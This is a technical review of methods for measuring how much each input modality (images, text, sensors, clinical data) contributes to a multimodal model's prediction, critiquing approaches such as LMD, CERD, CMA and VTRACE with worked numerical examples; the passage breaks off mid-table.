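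The parts add up exactly to the output, but they don't necessarily show how much each sensor affected it. In the second row of the table, the radar switched the neuron off. Without the radar, the camera and bias would have produced 1.5, but LMD gives the radar a part of 0. The stored ratios depend on all the sensors, so the camera part is not what the network would output from the camera alone.

To test the split, Park and colleagues replaced one sensor's input with data from an unrelated scene. They then measured how closely each part of the output correlated with its original version:

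| Model | Part of the output | Own sensor swapped | Other sensor swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Radar and camera | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The values of 1.00 follow from the procedure. Park and colleagues kept the ratios from the original scene, and with fixed ratios the camera part depends only on the camera input, so swapping the radar can't change it. The versions without stored ratios, which scored as low as 0.22, had to process the new scene in full. A fairer test would record new ratios after each swap and measure how much the camera part changes. Most of the LiDAR comparison figures are identical to the radar ones, which suggests a copying error.

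The bias part also contains more than constants. Its map shows some vehicles, even though this part receives no sensor data, because the stored ratios carry information about the scene. In models with attention, LMD also puts products of camera and radar features in the bias part, since they belong to neither sensor. If the interaction in the pneumonia example came from such a product, LMD would assign 1 to the image, 2 to the text and 1 to the bias. This result is useful, but the name "bias" is misleading because the last unit is an interaction.

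LMD takes two passes, while exact Shapley values for whole sensors take four with two sensors and eight with three. The saving is small for a car, so LMD is more useful for showing each sensor's contribution at every layer. In one scene, a vehicle showed up clearly in the radar contribution but only faintly in the camera contribution.

### Blocking information with noise

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduced M2IB for encoders such as CLIP. Earlier information bottleneck methods identified the least information a model needs to predict a known label. A captioned image has no separate label, so M2IB uses the image and caption as targets for each other.

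To explain the image, the method takes the activations f at one layer of the image encoder and adds noise:

z = λ × f + σ × (1 − λ) × ε

Here ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise remains. M2IB then adjusts the λ values to maximise:

average similarity between the noisy image and the caption − β × information kept about the image

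The second term uses an upper bound on the information, since the exact amount is too hard to calculate. Activations that matter for the match keep a high λ, and the rest turn into noise. M2IB does the same for the caption, with the image as the target.

Wang and colleagues report that M2IB outperformed gradient, perturbation and attention methods on CLIP, including on chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings. But a larger β removes more of the input, so the size of the highlighted area depends partly on the researcher's choice of β. The image and the caption also have separate settings and optimisations, so their λ values can't be added up to give each modality's share of the prediction.

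### Models with built-in contribution scores

Developers can design a model whose prediction is a sum of named contributions, instead of explaining a finished model. *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for diagnosis with missing data. In one task, it sorts 2,116 people into normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, using MRI, genetics, clinical assessments and laboratory samples. If a modality is missing, CERD generates a substitute from the others.

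A fusion layer combines all four modalities, and 11 branches then make separate predictions. One branch uses everything, four are each centred on one modality, and six on a pair. The final probability is a weighted sum:

p = Σ w_b × p_b

The weight w_b of branch b is higher if the branch's prediction is confident and its inputs are real rather than generated. The weight also includes a learned factor for each branch. To score the modalities, CERD divides each term w_b × p_b equally among the modalities assigned to that branch, then scales the totals to sum to 1.

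A version with only an image and a text could have an image branch with weight 0.3 that gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.9, a text branch with weight 0.3 that gives 0.6, and a joint branch with weight 0.4 that gives 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives terms of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.32, which sum to 0.77. Splitting the joint term equally gives the image 0.43 and the text 0.34, or 56% and 44% of the total. All the terms are positive, so a branch that gives the diagnosis a probability of only 0.1 still counts as slight support for it.

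This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. CERD was right 65.7% of the time on the Alzheimer's task, more often than any of the six models it was compared with. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when Wan and colleagues kept only the branch that uses everything.

The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but each one measures the contribution of a branch rather than a modality. Self-attention in the fusion layer mixes information from the four modalities before any branch makes a prediction, so the vectors used by the "MRI" branch may already contain clinical results. If the fusion layer copied a memory score into those vectors, the branch could predict Alzheimer's from that score alone, and CERD would attribute the branch's contribution to the MRI.

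An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows the problem. They took people with complete data, hid their genetic data and let CERD generate a substitute. The contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. They see this as evidence that the model relies less on generated data, though the weights are designed to favour real data. But the model had no genetic data in the second case, so the 16.8% attributed to genetics came entirely from the other three modalities.

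Their comparison with Shapley values also doesn't show whether CERD's MRI branch depends on the MRI. The Shapley values ranked MRI first for Alzheimer's too, but they came from two separately trained classifiers, so the agreement suggests only that MRI is useful for the task. Swapping MRI data between patients and recording which branches change would test the dependence directly. If the clinical branch also changed, its score would include some of the MRI's effect.

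Gates, which multiply each modality's vector by a weight before combining them, have the same problem if the vectors are already mixed. A larger gate also doesn't always mean a larger contribution, because the vectors can differ in scale. A gate of 0.9 on an image value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a gate of 0.1 on a text value of 5 adds 0.5. A branch's contribution comes from a single modality only if the branch uses that modality's encoder output before any mixing and its weight doesn't depend on the other modalities. A model made only of such branches is a late-fusion model, and it can't learn interactions between the modalities.

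## Choosing what replaces the removed data

Most of the methods so far compare the real input with a replacement, whether they work inside the network or only on its outputs. Each score is therefore relative to the replacement, and a different replacement can give a different score.

In a linear model, for example, replacing a feature's value x with r lowers the output by w(x − r), where w is the feature's weight. A feature that equals its replacement therefore scores zero, however large its weight.

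The pneumonia example assumed replacements that leave the model at 50%. Suppose the researchers instead replace the note with one that says "no disease". The model has learned to associate such notes with healthy patients, so the log-odds fall by 2 in the two runs without the real note. Or suppose they keep the blank note but use a black image, and the model lowers the log-odds by 1 whenever it receives one:

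| Replacements | v(none) | v(image) | v(text) | v(both) | Text's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral image, blank note | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 62.5% |
| Neutral image, "no disease" | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| Black image, blank note | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |

In the second row, the text adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The image's value is still 1.5, but its share falls from 37.5% to 25% because the total has grown from 4 to 6. The model and the patient are the same in all three rows.

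All of these shares are correct. The first explains why the model gives a probability of 98% rather than 50%, and the second explains why it gives 98% rather than 12%. A reader who sees only "75% text" can't tell which comparison it refers to.

### What the model receives instead

The same kind of replacement can mean different things in different modalities:

| Replacement | Image | Text | Table |
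|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Black area | Vectors that match no word | The average if columns are standardised, otherwise a literal zero, such as a heart rate of 0 |
| Average | Flat colour or a blend of many images | A vector that matches no word | A typical value, but a yes/no column becomes a fraction |
| Blur | Large shapes without fine detail | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Mask token | Possible if the model has one for patches | Familiar for a few words, less so for a whole note | Possible if the model has learned a "missing" marker |
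| Another sample | Someone else's scan | Someone else's note | Someone else's values |
| Generated content | What the generator expects there | A plausible sentence | Values predicted from the other data |

How much information a replacement removes depends on which features the model uses. On a chest X-ray, air is dark and dense tissue is white, so a black patch hides a white opacity but hardly changes the dark area around a collapsed lung. The patch may even resemble such an area. Blurring removes a hairline fracture but leaves an enlarged heart easy to see.

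A black image is rarely a neutral replacement. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave an image classifier pictures made entirely of common replacements, such as a single colour or noise, and it confidently predicted an object class for most of them. Vision-language models can also describe things that aren't there. In an example from *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model received a black image with a statement about basketball players and replied that "the image shows two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". It probably took the jerseys from the statement, in which case the effect of the black image depended on the text.

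An empty note is usually more familiar to the model than a black image, because hospital records are likely to contain short notes and some empty ones, but few if any black X-rays. If the model's output changes because the black image is unusual, that change counts towards the image's score, as in the third row of the first table. MM-SHAP, for instance, uses black patches for images and mask tokens for words, so some of the difference between its image and text shares may come from how the model handles each replacement.

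A blank image also differs from no image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action as before on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 10% when there was no image. Papers don't always distinguish the two. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the "no-image" condition is a black image, because some of the models can't run without an image.

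### Unfamiliar inputs and mismatched pairs

Deleting a modality can give the model an input unlike any in its training data, and swapping it can give the model a mismatched pair. *OmniTrace* (2026), which tests explanations of models that take video, audio, images and text, shows an unfamiliar input changing the output. Replacing a random text passage with average vectors cut the probability of each token in the model's answer to about 18% of its previous value, on average. Replacing the passage with blank tokens left it at 97%. Most random passages matter little to the answer, so most of the drop to 18% must come from the average vectors themselves. For video and audio, average vectors gave much the same results as black frames and silence.

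Mismatched pairs can mislead in a different way. If notes and X-rays nearly always agree in training, pairing a healthy person's note with an X-ray showing pneumonia tests how the model handles a contradiction. The result may be weak evidence of how the model uses the two when they agree.

The driving tests show that the two kinds of replacement can give very different results. One model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, made the same decision on 98.6% of frames when it received an image from another scene, but on none when it received a blank image. The image seems hardly to matter in the first test and to matter completely in the second. The model probably gives almost the same answer for any road and a different one when there is no road. If so, both results are correct, but only the swap shows that the particular road has little effect on the model's decision.

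Researchers can avoid many mismatches by drawing replacements that fit the data they keep, such as notes from patients with similar X-rays. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the result a conditional value function, as opposed to a marginal one, which draws replacements regardless of the data kept. The two agree only if the features are independent. The conditional version can give the X-ray a nonzero score even if the model ignores it, because knowing the X-ray changes which notes the researchers put in. It is therefore a poor choice for finding out what a fixed model uses.

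### How far the scores move

Swift and colleagues also tried vectors from other patients as replacements in their glioma model. The interaction share was 3.5%, close to the 3.0% with average vectors. This agreement is some reason to trust both figures over the much higher one with zeros.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It tests five versions of a model that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Each version handles missing data differently. Kamalov took 307 people with complete data and hid every combination of four modalities: MRI, a PET scan for amyloid, spinal fluid tests and genotype.

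Kamalov then calculated Shapley values for the same models against two references, the average of the training data and a sample of real training patients. The table shows how much of the total attribution went to modalities that the model never received, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution:

| What fills the gap | Compared with the average | Compared with sampled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.0% | 17.8% |
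| Twenty sets of values predicted from the other data | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Average values and a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| A learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Nothing (the model runs on fewer inputs) | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The 0.0% looks like a perfect result, but it follows from the arithmetic. The gap contains the average and the reference is the average, so x − r is zero. Against sampled patients, the same models have the second-highest phantom attribution of the five. The choice of reference can therefore decide which approach looks best, and it moved two of the other four figures by about 6 points. (Kamalov also writes that modalities outside a coalition take whatever normally fills the gap. That would make every figure in the table zero, so the calculations must have used the two references instead.)

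Kamalov argues that a faithful explanation should give a missing modality no credit. That is right if a doctor will read the score as evidence about the patient, but 17.8% can still be correct as a description of the model. An average amyloid value is lower than some patients' values and higher than others', so filling it in moves the prediction relative to theirs. An explanation could report this credit separately, under a label such as "assumed values".

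Predictive performance can't settle the choice. Kamalov's five versions had AUROCs between 0.881 and 0.897 with data missing, and the differences were within the margin of error. *MedFuse* (2022), which introduced a model that combines hospital records with chest X-rays, had earlier compared zeros with a learned vector for missing X-rays. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.843 with zeros and 0.853 with the learned vector, which the paper described as comparable.

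### Choosing a replacement by experiment

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, choose replacements by measuring how much each one disrupts the model. They work with models that read scanned documents, including LayoutLMv3, which uses the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image. The procedure has four steps:

1. List several candidate replacements for each modality.
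2. For every combination of candidates, replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input and measure the model's performance.
3. Average the results over all combinations that contain a given candidate.
4. For each modality, keep the candidate with the smallest average drop in performance.

For LayoutLMv3, this generally favoured an average image, mask tokens for words and zero vectors for positions. Saifullah and colleagues reason that all the candidate replacements remove the information, so any extra drop probably comes from unfamiliar input.

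The procedure's weakness is that it assumes all the candidates remove the same amount of content. A replacement that left the page almost readable would cause the smallest drop and be chosen. The procedure is safer with candidates such as black and average images, which both erase the content, than with a set that includes light blurring.

Picard and colleagues compared replacements on photographs. They measured how much information each replacement removed by the drop in the classifier's raw class scores, and how unfamiliar the resulting image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the common replacements, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

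They instead compute a blank for each model. They start from an image and adjust it until the input to the network's last layer is all zeros, so that the image carries no evidence for any class. The resulting images look very different across models, and they balanced removal and familiarity better than the common choices did. Whether this would work for fused models is less clear. Zeros from an image encoder may be an unusual input for the layers that combine the modalities, and zero vectors quadrupled the interaction share in the glioma model.

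Some researchers avoid relying on a single blank image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) runs a model with black, white, noisy and null images and takes the majority answer. Voting helps if the blanks bias the model in different ways, but it can't remove a bias they share. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B should have declined to answer questions about blank images, but it answered 72.6% of the time for black, 73.2% for white, 73.6% for noise and 74.6% for grey. A vote among these four would probably still produce an answer most of the time.

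A good generator can fill the gap left by removed data with something realistic, but Picard and colleagues object that it may put back the evidence it was meant to remove. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a husky outdoors in winter. It adds even more snow if the dog is removed. The classifier's output barely changes, even though its prediction depended entirely on the snow.

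### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses generators to search for a small, realistic edit that changes the prediction. The edited input then serves as the replacement. This method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients or weights.

The generators are diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged data. One restores images from noise and the other fills in missing lines of text. For a given case, CMA works as follows:

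1. **Propose text edits.** CMA hides some lines or sentences, and the text model suggests replacements. CMA drops suggestions that are much less likely than the best one. It picks among the rest with probability proportional to (π/π\*)ᵃ × (1 − p)ᵍ. Here π is the suggestion's likelihood under the text model, π\* is that of the best suggestion, and p is the classifier's probability for the original prediction after the edit. The settings a and g balance plausibility against changing the prediction.
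2. **Propose image edits.** CMA adds noise to the whole image or to one region, and the image model removes it step by step. Many candidates run side by side. At intervals, CMA copies the candidates that have lowered p the most and drops the others.
3. **Check the result.** CMA accepts an edited pair if the classifier now predicts a different class and still predicts that class after several rounds of slightly noising and restoring the image.
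4. **Run the four combinations.** CMA keeps up to a fixed number of accepted pairs, favouring those close to the original. It runs the classifier on the original pair, the edited pair and the two mixtures, then averages each result over the pairs it kept.

CMA uses these four results to calculate the same three terms as InterSHAP does for two modalities: the main effect of the image, the main effect of the text, and their interaction. In CMA, v is the log-odds of the original prediction and "none" is the edited pair, so the terms add up to the difference in log-odds between the original and edited pairs. Like InterSHAP, CMA uses the terms' absolute values to turn them into shares. With the "no disease" note from the first table, the terms would be 1 for the image, 4 for the text and 1 for the interaction, or 17%, 67% and 17%. That replacement would suit CMA because it changes the prediction.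 For any accepted edit, v(none) is zero or negative because another class is at least as likely as the original one.

If the search finds no acceptable edit, CMA uses the candidate with the lowest log-odds and marks the case as unsuccessful. The terms still add up, but they no longer explain a change in the prediction.

Hasić and colleagues measured the quality of the edits on coloured digits with short text records, and on chest X-rays with reports:

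| Measure | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the prediction | 100% | 98.5% |
| Similarity of image structure (1 is identical) | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| Overlap with the original text (1 is identical) | 0.852 | 0.678 |

The search selects for edits that are small and effective, so the good scores on both measures mainly show that the search succeeded. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't guarantee that an edit makes medical sense. For example, an edited X-ray can be 95% similar to the original and still show something no disease would cause.

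The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per case on one graphics processor, so a thousand cases would take 12 to 20 hours. Hasić and colleagues recommend CMA for audits rather than live use.

### The dermatology test

CMA can also explain a commercial model that returns probabilities for its answers. Hasić and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. They grouped the cases by the length of the description:

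| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

Hasić and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on text when there is more of it, which is consistent with Buckley and colleagues' findings. That is plausible, but the correlation between length and text share was only 0.36. The groups also contain different patients, and doctors may write more about conditions that are hard to recognise from a photograph. Shortening the descriptions of the same 47 cases would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

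The search itself could produce part of the trend, because a longer description has more sentences to edit, which gives CMA more chances to change the answer through the text. The interaction shares are harder to dismiss. They are 28% or more in every group, which suggests that separate scores for image and text would leave out a good deal in these cases.

### Does the search decide the answer?

CMA's shares depend on the generators and the search as well as on the classifier. This problem is most serious when editing either modality alone would change the prediction. CMA can edit both but doesn't have to. If it edits only the note, the "edited" image is the original image, so v(none) equals v(image) and v(text) equals v(both). The image and interaction terms are then both zero, and the text gets 100%. If the search had changed the X-ray first, the image could have gotten 100% for the same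 patient and model.

The search also treats the two modalities differently. CMA uses the classifier's scores both to propose and to select text edits, but only to select image edits. The edited pair may be realistic, but the two mixtures can still be mismatched because CMA doesn't check whether the original image fits the edited note.

Hasić and colleagues accept most of this. They state that the contributions depend on the search rules and the generators, that the unequal guidance can affect which edits CMA finds, and that the shares describe contrasts for one model rather than causes in the world. They defend CMA as a way to pick out cases for review. If every case goes through the same search, an unusual split between image and text can still be a useful warning, and the reviewer can look at the edit.

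This is a reasonable defence for audits, and the search does seem repeatable in easy cases. On classifiers built to rely on one modality, three runs with different random seeds gave average shares within about a percentage point of each other. But in those classifiers only one modality can change the prediction, so the search has few options. The objection concerns cases where both can, and in those cases a share means little unless the edit is shown with it. A 67% share for text means something different if the edited note reads "no disease" than if it only leaves out the word "cough".

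## Why scores for different data types are hard to compare

Even with the replacement inputs fixed, two researchers can report different modality shares for an image and a note from the same patch and word scores, because combining many scores into one share requires several more choices.

### Positive and negative scores

Suppose an X-ray has two patches that score +3 and −3, and the note has one word that scores +1. The image's share depends on how the researcher adds these up:

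| Rule | Image | Text | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Count only positive scores | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| L2 norm | 4.24 | 1 | 81% |
| Absolute values | 6 | 1 | 86% |

If the effects add up, removing the whole image would leave the output unchanged, so 0% correctly describes the image's net effect. But covering either patch would move the output three times as far as hiding the word, so the model is using the image. A clinician would want to know that the X-ray contains strong evidence in both directions, which can't be seen from a score of 0%.

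Shares calculated from signed totals can also be negative or exceed 100%, so they don't make sense as fractions of a whole. If the second patch scored −3.5, the image's total would be −0.5 and the overall total 0.5, which would make the image's share −100% and the text's 200%.

Absolute values avoid this, but they stop errors from cancelling. Suppose a model ignores the image, and a method that estimates scores from random masks gives each of the 196 image patches a score of +0.01 or −0.01 instead of 0. The signed total would be close to zero, but the absolute total is 1.96. If the text is a single word that scores 1, the unused image gets 66% of the combined total.

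### Shares without totals

Any share, including MM-SHAP's, leaves out the size of the effect, which causes a further problem when researchers average over patients. Suppose the image and text scores are 0.01 and 0.03 for the first patient, and 3 and 1 for the second. The image's shares are 25% and 75%, which average 50%. Adding up the scores before dividing gives the image a share of 3.01/4.04, or about 75%.

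MM-SHAP computes shares for each patient and then averages them, so a patient whose prediction hardly depends on either input counts as much as any other. Gapp and colleagues average the changes in output before computing shares, so a few patients with large changes can determine the result. Both methods are reasonable, but their shares aren't comparable with each other.

### Log-odds or probabilities

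In the pneumonia example, the image's share using Shapley values is 37.5% in log-odds and 34% in probabilities. Using removal scores, it is 40% in log-odds and 29% in probabilities.

With two modalities, switching between the two scales can't change which one has the larger Shapley value. The difference between the two values is v(image) − v(text), and a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. With three modalities the order can change. Suppose a model also receives lab values, and some of its outputs are:

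| Inputs kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 73.1% |
| Note | 0 | 50.0% |
| Image and lab values | 4 | 98.2% |
| Note and lab values | 6 | 99.8% |

The image's Shapley value minus the note's is the change in the model's output when the image replaces the note, averaged over two cases, one without the lab values and one with them. In log-odds, this average is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the note matters more. In probabilities, it is (23.1 − 1.6)/2, or about 11 percentage points, so the image matters more.

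The right scale depends on how the scores will be used. Probabilities suit a doctor who acts on any risk above 50%, because a rise from 98.2% to 99.8% rarely changes a treatment. Log-odds are more useful in a screening programme, where the decision to offer a further test can depend on whether the chance of disease is 2% or 0.2%.

### Repeated evidence

Suppose a model adds 2 to its output if it sees an opacity on the X-ray, and another 2 if the note contains the word "cough". The opacity covers four patches, and any one of them is enough. The image and the text contribute equally, yet common methods disagree:

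| Method | Each patch | Word | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one piece at a time | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Linear fit to random masks, L2 norm | 0.25 | 2 | 20% |
| Linear fit to random masks, absolute values | 0.25 | 2 | 33% |
| Shapley values of features | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

The linear fits use equally likely masks and no penalties. Each patch gets only 0.25 because it changes the output only when the other three are hidden, which happens in an eighth of the masks.

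Even the Shapley values, which give the correct share, rank the word first, with four times the score of any patch. Someone who reads only the top of the list would conclude that the text matters most. This problem especially affects images because neighbouring patches often show the same thing, whereas a lab value usually appears once in a table.

### How finely to divide each modality

Cutting an image into more patches can raise or lower its total score, depending on how the patches interact, so researchers need a rule for choosing patch size. MM-SHAP uses about as many patches as there are text tokens, so that neither modality has far more pieces than the other. However, a longer caption then means smaller patches for the same photograph.

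Researchers sometimes choose the size of the hidden region for how the resulting map looks. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the heatmap method of that name, also covers maps made by hiding one square of an image at a time. It compares six sizes of square, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and chooses 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That is a good enough reason if the reader only wants to see where the important region is, but not if the scores are used to calculate each modality's share of the prediction.

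Gapp and colleagues' appendix shows that the estimated contributions depend on how finely the inputs are divided, which contradicts their statement that larger patches do not substantially affect the estimates. For the chest model that combines a ResNet with an MLP, they divided the image into between 1 and 256 patches and the report into between 1 and 32 pieces. The image's share rose as they cut either modality more finely. With 16 pieces each, the image contributed 24% and the text 76%. In their main results, which used 196 patches and treated every word separately, the same model's split was 59% image and 41% text.

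The choice of pieces therefore reversed which modality seemed to matter more. Text alone did far better than images alone on this task, so the reversal also removes one of the two exceptions to the paper's observation that the modality with the larger share does better alone.

Two effects described above could explain the pattern. If patches push the output in opposite directions, their effects cancel when the whole image is hidden but are all counted when patches are hidden one at a time. If several words in a report describe the same finding, hiding one of them changes the output little, but hiding the whole report changes it a lot. Gapp and colleagues did not test either explanation.

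They recommend 16 pieces for each modality in this case and say that other settings overestimate the text or the image, but they have no independent measure of each modality's true share to support this. Their general rule is to find the largest possible number of pieces for each modality and halve the smallest of these numbers. For their eye model, whose table has seven entries, this rule would divide the photograph into only three or four pieces, but they used 240.

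LEMON instead corrects for the number of pieces when it fits its surrogate. The penalty that can remove a whole modality has the weight:

τ_m = √(number of pieces in m) × γ_m

Here γ_m is larger for modalities whose pieces vary less across the masks. An image with 100 regions gets a factor of 10 and a five-word question a factor of 2.2, which offsets the image's advantage of having more coefficients. But this correction affects the fit, not the later sum. Qin and colleagues also describe an optional last step that refits the coefficients of only the selected pieces, which weakens the correction further.

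LEMON's two summaries can favour different modalities. If 16 image regions each have a coefficient of 0.25 and one word has a coefficient of 2, LEMON ranks the text first, because its L2 norm is 2 and the image's is 1. But the shares use absolute values, so the image gets 67%. Qin and colleagues propose normalising the coefficients within each modality before calculating shares, but leave this for future work.

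### A heatmap beside a bar chart

In many medical papers, the scores for different data types don't even have the same unit. Brima and colleagues trained models on 3D brain scans and seven clinical variables to sort people into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups. Their heatmaps, made with a variant of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, show only relative activation, while their SHAP bars show changes in the model's output.

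In one of their examples, a model trained on scans alone correctly classified a healthy person, but both fused models classified the same person as mildly impaired. The fused models' heatmaps and SHAP bars can't show whether the clinical variables caused the mistake, because there is no way to compare the intensity of a heatmap region with the length of a SHAP bar. Running each fused model on all four combinations of real and replaced scans and clinical variables would answer this directly.

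Brima and colleagues also compared two ways of fusing the data. One joins the scan's vector to the table's vector, and the other uses cross-attention. The two models performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.855, and predicted the same classes for the three people shown. But their SHAP profiles for the clinical variables differed. Brima and colleagues conclude that the fusion mechanism changed the relative contributions of these variables.

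The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mechanism, though, because the two models were trained separately, and training the same design twice might also change the profiles. The cross-attention, as described, also does very little. The table is a single vector, so its attention weight is always 1, and the model only adds a transformed version of that vector to the scan's vector and normalises the result. The profiles do show that two models can give the same diagnoses while using the clinical variables differently.

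In a study of two datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the clinical variables in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96. This agreement gives some reassurance about the ranking, but it isn't evidence of how much the clinical variables together contributed to the prediction compared with the scan.

Brima and colleagues suggest that future work use integrated gradients for both modalities. That would put all the scores in one unit, but the number of features in each modality would still affect the comparison. Each scan has 128³ (about 2.1 million) volume elements, while the table has seven columns. If the absolute values of the scores are summed, tiny errors across the scan could outweigh every clinical variable.

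### VTRACE: tracing scores through a model's reasoning

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan and colleagues introduce VTRACE, the most direct attempt to rank image patches and words in one list. It explains vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They argue that earlier methods rank images too low because scores for patches and words have different scales, and because much of the image's influence reaches the answer indirectly, through words in the reasoning.

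**Scoring direct connections.** In each layer, tokens pass vectors to later tokens, and attention weights set how much of each vector arrives. Let fᵢ be the vector that token i passes on through one attention head, and Δⱼ the total update that token j receives. Vectors from the same modality have a part in common, which doesn't help to tell one patch from another. VTRACE subtracts it:

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − average f over all input tokens of the same modality

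It then measures how well the rest lines up with the update:

Wᵢⱼ = average over layers of [ Σ αⱼᵢ (f̃ᵢ · Δⱼ) ]⁺ / ‖Δⱼ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads, αⱼᵢ is the attention weight from j to i, and the plus sign means negative results become zero. VTRACE therefore counts only positive scores for each connection, so evidence against the answer gets no separate score.

**Adding up all paths.** VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ. Multiplying Ŵ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is:

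R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, so length carries no extra penalty. The series ends because tokens can only influence later ones. The formula on the right gives the exact sum without listing the paths.

Suppose an image patch has a direct connection of 0.01 to the answer and a connection of 0.4 to the word "cap" in the model's reasoning, and "cap" has a connection of 0.5 to the answer. The patch's total connection to the answer is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.21. In a real example with a police officer's cap, the relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct connections, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

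The score of token r is then:

u_r = (1 + In_r) × Out_r

Out_r is the sum of R from r to the part of the response being explained, and In_r is the sum of R from all earlier tokens to r. A path from a patch through a word to the answer raises the scores of both the patch and the word, so the scores don't divide the output into separate parts. The formula may also favour text, because the image comes before the question in the prompt. Patches can therefore add to In_r for words in the question, but those words can't add to In_r for patches.

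**Calibrating the two modalities.** Finally, VTRACE measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when padding replaces the image, the text or both. Call these drops D_I, D_T and D_B. The Shapley values of the two modalities are:

φ_I = (D_I + D_B − D_T)/2

φ_T = (D_T + D_B − D_I)/2

The image's share is s = φ_I/(φ_I + φ_T), and VTRACE multiplies every image score by:

λ = s/(1 − s) × (sum of text scores / sum of image scores)

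With the numbers from the pneumonia example, the drops are 2, 3 and 4, so the Shapley values are again 1.5 and 2.5, and s/(1 − s) is 0.6. If the raw text scores sum to 10 and the raw image scores to 0.5, λ is 12. Multiplying by λ raises an image patch's score from 0.3 to 3.6, so the patch outranks a word with a score of 2, but the order within each modality stays the same.

VTRACE skips this step and keeps the raw scores if either Shapley value or either sum of scores is zero or negative. This can easily happen, for instance when an image makes the response less likely, so a reader should know which explanations use raw scores.

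The calibration also measures the likelihood of the whole response, including its wording. The model uses the earlier part of the response to predict each token, so once the reasoning has mentioned a cap, the image may add little to the prediction of later words about it. The share therefore describes how much the image helps predict the text, which may differ from how much it helped determine the answer.

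### Does the calibration work?

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven earlier methods, mainly on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture. The ten highest-scoring tokens from two of the earlier methods, IFR and FlashTrace, included answer letters and punctuation but no image patches, while VTRACE's top ten included seven image patches. In another example, about a quarter of VTRACE's top 10% of tokens came from the image, compared with almost none for the earlier methods.

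Few patches at the top of a list are not proof of an error, because an image's evidence may be spread over many patches that each matter less than a word. Deletion and insertion tests are better evidence. Yuan and colleagues blurred patches and replaced words with padding, starting with the highest scores, and measured how fast the likelihood of the original response fell. They then restored the pieces in the same order. The table shows the results when patches and words share one ranking:

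| Benchmark | Insertion: best earlier method | Insertion: VTRACE | Deletion: best earlier method | Deletion: VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| MathVista | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| MMMU | 0.629 | 0.660 | 0.178 | 0.159 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.212 | 0.181 |
| MathVerse | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.255 | 0.207 |

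Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better, so VTRACE did best on all six. On average, it improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0%. It also led in nearly all tests on three other models, with narrow exceptions on the two InternVL3.5 models.

Calibration accounts for little of this, as Yuan and colleagues found when they removed one component at a time:

| Version | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
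|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.599 | 0.200 |
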